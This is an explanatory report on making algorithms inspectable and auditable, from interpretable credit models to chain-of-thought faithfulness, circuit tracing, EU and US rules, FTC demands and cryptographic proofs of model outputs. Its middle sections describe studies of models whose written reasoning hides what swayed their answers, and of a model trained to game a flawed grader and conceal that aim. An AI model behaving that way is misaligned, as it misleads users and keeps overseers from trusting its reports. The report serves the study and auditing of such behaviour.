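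Rudin replies that bias is easier to detect and debate in a model people can read. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because race was a factor in its own approximation of the secret formula. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If the formula had been public, both sides could have checked this at once and argued about whether it is fair to count criminal history. Her reply is convincing about finding the source of a disparity, but someone still has to measure the disparity.

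### Whether people catch the errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can read a model notice when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. The predictions were the same in all versions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from what people could see.

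The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group without a model. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

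The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but essentially disappeared when people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. A lender could apply both findings by asking loan officers to write down their own judgment before they see the score, and by flagging unusual applicants.

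The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and experienced loan officers might do better. The researchers also benefited from a readable model. They could see the $350,000 in the formula, so they knew an extra bathroom would distort the model's estimate, and they designed the test apartment accordingly. Readability may therefore help someone looking for a model's weak points more than someone working through a pile of applications.

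### Who would prove that a black box is necessary

Rudin's proposed rule would forbid black-box models in decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. In her Senate statement, she applies the rule to at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She exempts models that are always right or whose answers people can easily check. The rule presumably wouldn't cover low-stakes decisions such as pricing headphones.

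The company that wants to use a black box would have to justify it, which makes sense because the company has the data. But it would have to prove that no interpretable model can do as well, and it would benefit from not looking very hard. *XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the result depends on which alternatives the company tries. On one of seven datasets, logistic regression scored 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while XGBoost, a black box made of many trees, scored 0.64. A company that stopped there would seem to have proved its case, but an interpretable neural network scored 0.63 on the same dataset.

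Honest experts can be wrong too. The organisers of the FICO competition didn't expect anyone to build an accurate interpretable model, so they would probably have certified in good faith that a black box was necessary. A regulator would do better to set aside some past loan records, invite anyone to submit an interpretable model and use those records to test it against the lender's own model. NIST, the American standards agency, already tests facial recognition algorithms from any developer, and Rudin suggests extending the programme to other algorithms. For credit, outsiders would need secure access to borrowers' records. The test would also provide little evidence about people the lender had always refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

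The regulator would have to decide what "equally accurate" means. If any difference counts, a lender with enough records can nearly always find a tiny one that favours its black box. Baesens and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.01 in AUC as practically irrelevant. Using that margin, they estimate an 87 per cent probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression, but only a 57 per cent probability that it is better than CatBoost. A regulator could use a similar margin for lending, and a wider one where a wrong decision is especially hard to challenge without seeing the model.

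Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would let a company keep its black box but require it to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be a sensible first step for lenders, since it would produce the evidence needed for a ban. The rule need not be expensive to follow. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) already advises developers to start with a simple model, add complexity gradually and measure the gain each time. A lender that did this would only have to publish its results, though a regulator would still need to check that it had made a reasonable effort to make the simple models accurate.

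Neither rule would require a company to show anyone its model. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Companies have a reason to keep simple models secret, because a rival can copy a five-line point system far more easily than a neural network. Rudin acknowledges that a company selling individual predictions could lose its profits this way, and suggests paying developers a lump sum to build models that the public can use for free.

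## Can large language models be opened to inspection?

Rudin offers no interpretable substitute for the large language models behind chatbots, so anyone who wants to know why a chatbot recommended one pair of headphones over another has to inspect the model itself. Researchers can partly do this, but not yet well enough to establish why it made a particular recommendation. Lawmakers have mostly asked instead for documents, published safety plans, and a notice that the customer is dealing with a machine.

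A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of one. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Retailers use these models to answer customers' questions. Chatbots built on them recommend products, and some programs also place the order. In April 2025, Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a feature that buys from other retailers' websites on a customer's behalf.

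Some disputes about chatbots can be settled without inspecting the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal only had to compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. A biased recommendation is harder to prove. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for headphones under €100, and it recommends a €94 pair for its sound. She can't see the operator's standing instructions to the model, which include a note that this brand pays a commission. Everything in the answer may be true even if the commission determined which pair the assistant recommended.

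Researchers look for the cause in the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and in the computations inside the network.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are another output of the same network, and nothing guarantees that they show how the model reached its answer, even though they read like an explanation.

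Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a pointer to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent.

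If the shopping assistant behaved like that version of Claude, out of 100 shoppers whose recommendation changed because of the commission, 25 could find the commission in the reasoning, while 75 would find only an argument about sound quality.

The model may have invented that argument. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of this evidence, describes a trigonometry problem that involved multiplying a cosine by five and came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model's working gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, but an analysis of the network showed that the model had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the hint. The review also covers cases where the written steps contain an error but the final answer is right, because the network corrected the error without writing the correction down. An inspector who checked such working line by line would find a mistake that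 had no effect on the result.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests that plant hints in exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that justify the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one thing is larger than another, and yes again when the two are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

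The results depend heavily on whether researchers check a model's reasoning or its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, from reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both its reasoning and its answer in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. In total, the reasoning mentioned the hint in nearly 88 per cent of cases, and the answer in about a third. Users mostly read the answer, and several companies show them at most a summary of the reasoning.

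The studies that reported 25 per cent and 88 per cent tested different models and may not have counted mentions in the same way, so the difference between the figures does not show that reasoning has become more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study using hints, cites evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good faithfulness score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning will be faithful when it gives shopping advice.

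Developers can train models to mention hints more often. *CRoS* (2026), named after its training method, gives examples of questions that came with false metadata listing a wrong answer as peer-reviewed. The CRoS model and a model trained with an older method both gave that answer, but only the CRoS model named the metadata as its source. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. An assistant trained this way might tell the shopper about the commission and still recommend the €94 pair, but she could at least discount the advice.

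The newest models may write out less of their reasoning, which would leave regulators less to check. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first report of this had caused undue alarm, because they had limited how much the model reasons this way. These findings concern how much a model can do without writing it out, not how often it omits an influence on its answer.

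### Tracing the computation inside the network

Each neuron in a neural network computes a single number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. For years this didn't seem to work. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

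Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network to stand in for the neurons of the first. Its units are called features, which here means patterns inside the network and not inputs such as a customer's postcode. The training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The error measures how far the stand-in's outputs are from those of the original neurons. The penalty grows with the number and strength of active features, and λ sets its weight. This penalty trains the stand-in to use few features at a time, which tends to give each a recognisable meaning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the researchers trained a stand-in with up to 30 million features. They label a feature by reading the passages in which it is active.

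The researchers then trace how the features produced one output. The direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, so a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Drawing all these influences gives a graph that can have millions of connections. A program removes the least important parts, and the smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. It can still have tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand.

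The graph describes the stand-in, which may reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. The researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut the model used alongside the two steps.

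Such successes are selected cases. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. In tests on a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of prompts. Adding correction terms can force a match on a single prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms. The graphs also don't explain attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. In the headphone example, a graph might show that information came from the commission note, but not why the model used that note rather than the customer reviews.

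In the experiment that most resembles a biased recommendation, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to please a flawed grading system and to conceal this. The grader favoured recipes with chocolate, for example, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found features that represented the grader's preferences, and suppressing those features changed the answer to vegetables. This is much better evidence of a hidden influence than the model's own statements. But most of the influence towards chocolate came through other paths, apparently a habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe. The researchers also had the advantage over a regulator of knowing what had been planted.

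*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including feature attribution, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An expert who presents a tidy graph to a court should be able to show that the same method finds nothing similar in a random network.

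Leading laboratories have partly moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems on which it could make measurable progress. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has also shifted towards safety work that is useful within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

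### Are single neurons already readable?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the stand-in networks may be unnecessary because most neurons already have a clear job. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the early evidence for the opposite view. The essay estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

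According to this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things expanded from one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues at Goodfire (2026) then studied a related model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the neurons they examined, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that a neuron would respond to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

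Support also came from Anthropic in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron activates for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

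The main published objection so far concerns the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its error within the same 2.9 per cent. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At the higher figure, a 100-token recommendation involves more than 28 million activations. The 90 per cent estimate has not yet been tested directly.

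Both sides could be right, since individual neurons can be readable even if a model has too many of them to read. The evidence that individual neurons are more readable than researchers used to think is fairly strong, at least in open models. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is unknown whether this holds for the closed models behind most commercial assistants. A neuron that adds a brand's name shows that the model was about to recommend the brand, but not whether it did so because of the sound or the commission.

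A more practical use may be to compare two versions of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons help auditors discover behaviour added by further training. If a shop had trained an open model to favour its own brand, an auditor with both versions could look for the neurons that changed. This wouldn't help if the shop had only written the preference into the model's instructions, because instructions don't change the parameters.

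### What a regulator could conclude about one recommendation

Suppose a consumer authority investigating the €94 headphones has the model's written reasoning and experts to help examine its inner computations.

| What the authority finds | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning cites the commission | The note probably played a part | Whether the answer would have differed without it |
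| The reasoning doesn't mention the commission | Almost nothing | Whether the commission decided the answer |
| Suppressing features related to the commission changes the recommendation | Those features contributed to this answer | What else contributed, and how much |
| Tracing finds no such features | Very little | Whether the method missed them |

Both kinds of evidence are better at raising suspicion than at dispelling it, so a company should not be able to clear itself just by producing reasoning that never mentions money.

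The authority would learn more by deleting the commission note and asking again. Because these models pick partly at random among likely words, it would have to repeat the question many times. Suppose the assistant recommends the €94 pair in 620 of 1,000 runs with the note and in 410 without it. If the note never steers the model away from the brand, it accounts for about 210 of the 620 recommendations. That is good evidence of a biased practice, but the chance that a particular shopper received the recommendation because of the note is only about a third. Fish and colleagues ran a similar test when they rewrote the notes of their pricing models.

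### What developers must document and publish

The EU's AI Act, like the Indian competition authority's guidance on self-audits, relies more on documents than on explanations of individual outputs. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, provide more limited information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

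A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. It includes a standard form for the documentation. Signatories that develop the most powerful models also commit to writing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

These documents could help an authority learn what data a developer used or what tests it ran. They wouldn't settle the headphone case, because the shopping assistant's operator, not the model's developer, wrote the commission note. The authority would do better to demand the operator's instructions and its contract with the brand, since the best evidence may be outside the model, as with RealPage.

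American state laws focus on disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but neither law offers much help with smaller consumer harms, such as buying the wrong headphones.

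Article 50 of the AI Act applies more directly to the shopper. Since 2 August 2026, it has required developers to design AI systems that tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless this is obvious. The shopper would learn that no human had recommended the headphones, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her about the commission. Other consumer rules on hidden advertising might. The duty also covers only interactions with people, so if her own software agent negotiates with the shop's chatbot, there may be no one to notify.

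Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse, judging by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers on what they publish about their data, models and risks. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score in the latest edition, from December 2025, was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 and, according to the same source, share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

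Large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic tend to get middling transparency scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The index covers 13 models, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), and newer models have since replaced them. It measures what companies publish, so it can't reflect documents that only the AI Office sees.

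### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

A consumer protection agency can also demand a developer's internal records. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents that they had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

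Each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source's account summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Unlike the FTC's orders on personalised pricing, these are civil investigative demands, which the agency uses to gather evidence for a possible case.

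The probe concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, which may explain the request for marketing materials. If a company advertised a safeguard and its own incident reports showed the safeguard failing, the FTC could argue that the advertising was deceptive without examining the model's internal workings. The agency has not accused either company of this. Later in October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

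## What can an auditor find out, with and without inside access?

The FTC can compel OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal records, but most people who check an algorithm start with much less access. An auditor outside a company can often show that it charges some customers more than others. She usually needs the company's data, documents or model to find out why, or to be reasonably sure that there is no such difference.

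### From test purchases to the model itself

Two surveys of investigation methods, the CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) and the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), cover much the same techniques. For the headphone shop, in rising order of access, the main ones are:

| Technique | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test purchases by hired shoppers | What real people paid | Which of the many differences between the shoppers mattered |
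| Automated collection of displayed prices | How thousands of prices vary by product and time | Prices that depend on a customer's account or history |
| Invented customers | Whether changing one detail changes the price | How the shop treats people with real histories |
| Data donated by users | What real customers see | Customers who don't volunteer, and often those on phones |
| Queries through a programming interface | Exact comparisons, quickly and in bulk | Anything the shop's interface doesn't return |
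| The shop's data and experiment logs | Who paid what, and what the shop learned from its own tests | Whatever the shop never recorded or tested |
| Code review | The program's goal, inputs and written rules | What a trained model does with those inputs |
| Inspection of the model | Which inner computations affect a price | Much of what happens in a large neural network |

Outsiders have to separate personalisation from ordinary variation. In a 2014 study that the CMA cites, Anikó Hannák and colleagues ran identical accounts side by side on shopping sites. Any difference between two identical accounts was noise, so they could subtract it from the differences between accounts that varied in, for example, purchase history. Another team audited Uber's surge pricing in 2015 by imitating its app, so they could choose what data to send and record every response.

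Invented customers allow the cleanest comparison because the auditor controls every detail. But they have little history, and the shop's model may treat someone who has never bought anything very differently from a regular customer. Outsiders also struggle when several programs interact. They can measure a rise in headphone prices across a market, but they can hardly tell which seller's software caused it.

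### How many prices are enough?

Suppose an auditor suspects that the shop charges people in one district €2 more on average than people in another. Prices vary anyway, with a standard deviation of €10. The number of purchases she needs in each district is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²

where σ is the standard deviation and *d* is the gap. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent if there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a €2 gap, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 4, or 392 purchases per district. A gap of €1 is half as large but takes four times as many, about 1,570.

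If she makes 392 purchases per district and the true gap is €1, she has only a 29 per cent chance of detecting it. A result of "no significant difference" therefore rules out only gaps big enough for that audit to detect.

She can save a lot of work by pairing her observations. If she requests a quote from each district at the same moment for the same headphones, variation between products and times of day cancels out. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of €4, about 32 pairs would be enough. She doesn't need to buy anything unless the shop changes its prices at the checkout.

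Testing for several kinds of discrimination at once pushes the required sample size back up. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an auditor who tests 20 unrelated characteristics, none of which affects the price, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The usual correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 20, which raises the sample needed to detect a €2 gap from 392 to about 750 per group.

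### What the company's records add

Both the CMA and the OECD advise investigators to learn what a program is for before they read any code. Internal documents can show what the engineers told the software to maximise and which risks they noticed. Experiment logs may be even more useful, because online companies constantly show different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compare the results. If the shop has ever removed the postcode from its pricing model for half its visitors, the log already contains the comparison the auditor was trying to make from outside, with far more data. If it has not, she could ask the shop to run the experiment. The CMA suggests that such a trial might be the most effective way to audit many automated decisions, though it requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

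An auditor often learns less from reading the code than one might expect. The CMA points out that malicious code survives in open-source software that anyone can read, and that a reader can't see how a program will interact with live data. An auditor can learn more by running the code on chosen inputs, and reading it first helps her choose better ones. For example, if she finds a line that checks the customer's phone battery, she knows to test customers with low batteries, which an outsider might never think to do.

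Simple formulas are an exception. Italy's competition authority was able to describe how Amazon scored offers for its Buy Box, apparently with a weighted sum of five variables.

Australia's consumer authority had unusually full access in its case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose advertising said it would find users "the best price". According to the OECD, the authority's data scientists obtained the source code and the input and output data, and reviewed the code line by line. The two sides' expert witnesses used different methods to work out which inputs mattered most to the ranking, and reached different conclusions. But they agreed that in about 66 per cent of listings the offer Trivago displayed most prominently wasn't the cheapest. The court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and the company eventually paid a fine of A$44.7 million.

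The experts disagreed much as the explanation methods that Krishna and colleagues compared did, but this mattered little here because the advertisement was a claim about results. Inside access still helped because the authority could count from the company's own data and didn't have to defend a sample.

### Is access to outputs enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system will miss important failures. One reason is that there can be too many possible inputs to test. A pricing model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible combinations of them. Suppose it adds a surcharge when ten particular inputs are all "yes", and each is as likely to be "yes" as "no". One customer in 1,024 pays the surcharge, so an auditor who tests 392 random customers has about a two-in-three chance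 of missing it.

A company that knows how auditors test can also give them different answers from those it gives other users. The headphone shop might recognise newly created accounts and quote them a standard price. And an auditor who finds a fault from outside may not be able to tell which part of the system caused it, because she can't, for example, test an output filter separately from the model.

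White-box access helps partly because the auditor no longer has to guess which inputs will make the model fail. She can use the parameters to calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input, then adjust the inputs in the direction that leads fastest towards a failure. She can also retrain a copy of the model slightly to see whether it has abilities that its developer suppressed rather than removed.

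Casper and colleagues argue that inside access can help an auditor show that a fault is absent. An auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics can test a thousand conversations and find no pandering, but it may still appear in the next one. She has much stronger evidence if she can show that nobody could tell from the model's inner computations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, since the model can't act on a distinction it doesn't represent. In practice, this evidence is only as good as her search for the distinction. In a pricing model, such a search would often find information about customers' income or ethnicity whether or not the model uses it, because postcodes and purchases reveal a good deal about both.

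They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find the hidden aim of the model that put chocolate in soup. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports the case for more access, but because the successful teams had both the parameters and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

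The main reply is that the law usually judges what a company does to people, and an auditor can observe that from outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice, works for every kind of model, and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google went further and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point, since a reader can learn little from source code alone, but the claim doesn't extend to training data, parameters or internal documents.

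How far the reply holds depends on the legal rule. Trivago's advertisement was false if the top offer usually wasn't the cheapest, whatever the reason. Outputs are much weaker evidence when a rule restricts the data a company may use, as the bans on personalised pricing and the RealPage settlement do. Outputs also count for less in American lending now that Regulation B has dropped the effects test, because evidence that a lender meant to discriminate is more likely to be in an email than in the outputs.

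Companies worry that inside access could leak their models, but Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can do their work without taking a copy. A company could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers through an interface that returns results but not parameters. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model first, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into facilities. Designing an interface that is flexible enough for auditors but prevents them from reconstructing the model remains an open problem.

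### Proof without publication

Even an auditor who has examined a model in a secure room normally can't tell whether the company uses that model on its customers. Cryptography can make this checkable. The headphone shop would first publish a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's parameters. Nobody can recover the parameters from the string, and the shop can't later find a different model that matches it. When the shop quotes a customer €94, it would attach a proof that the committed model produces €94 from the data entered for her. She could check the proof with a program, without seeing the model.

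Many such proofs rely on a fact about polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x*. Two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* can be equal at no more than *d* values of *x*. The shop encodes its calculation as polynomials that match only if every step is correct, and the customer's program compares them at a random value of *x*. If *d* is a billion and there are 2¹²⁸ values to choose from, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 2⁹⁸, so the program doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. Further random numbers hide the parameters.

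A company can prove test results in a similar way. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a scheme in which a developer proves how its committed model performed on a dataset. Users can later challenge the developer to prove that the same model is serving them. A lender could use such a scheme to prove that its model approves two groups at similar rates on a regulator's test file, without revealing the formula.

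For large language models the cost has been prohibitive. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with outside cryptographers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how it performed on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters:

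- Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One high-end graphics chip proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds.
- The proof for that request is nearly 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

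Proving an answer that costs a tenth of a cent to compute would therefore cost about seven cents. But a company needn't prove every answer. If an auditor picks one request in a thousand to be proved after they are answered, the proofs add only about 7 per cent to the cost of computing the answers. If the company had secretly used another model for 1 per cent of requests, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the company couldn't produce a valid proof for it. Models for prices and credit are usually far smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, so proving their decisions should be much cheaper.

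A valid proof doesn't show that the price was fair or lawful, that anyone understands it, or that the inputs were true. The shop could use a second, uncommitted model to estimate each customer's willingness to pay and feed the estimate into the first as if it were a fact about her, and the proof would still pass. The software is also a risk. FlashProve's developers used a proof assistant to verify its security properties, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that their paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. The technique is most useful alongside an audit, because it ties each decision to the model that the auditor examined.

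### New York City's hiring audits

Audits also depend on a law that requires companies to commission them. New York City has enforced such a law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

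An auditor can run the required test without access to the model. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of candidates the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

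In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of employers using automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because they couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the tool is exempt.

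In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

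The law's design explains most of this. Rejected candidates seldom know that a tool scored them, so few will complain. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives those candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation. Nobody keeps a list of employers that use these tools, so when an employer hasn't published an audit, an inspector can't tell whether it needed one. The EU's audits under the Digital Services Act avoid this problem because they apply to platforms that the Commission has named. A public register and a duty to record why a tool is exempt would probably improve New York's law more than a better test of bias would.

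### An evaluator that could not publish its evidence

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had far more access to Anthropic than New York's auditors need, but it could publish only part of what it learned. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

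METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

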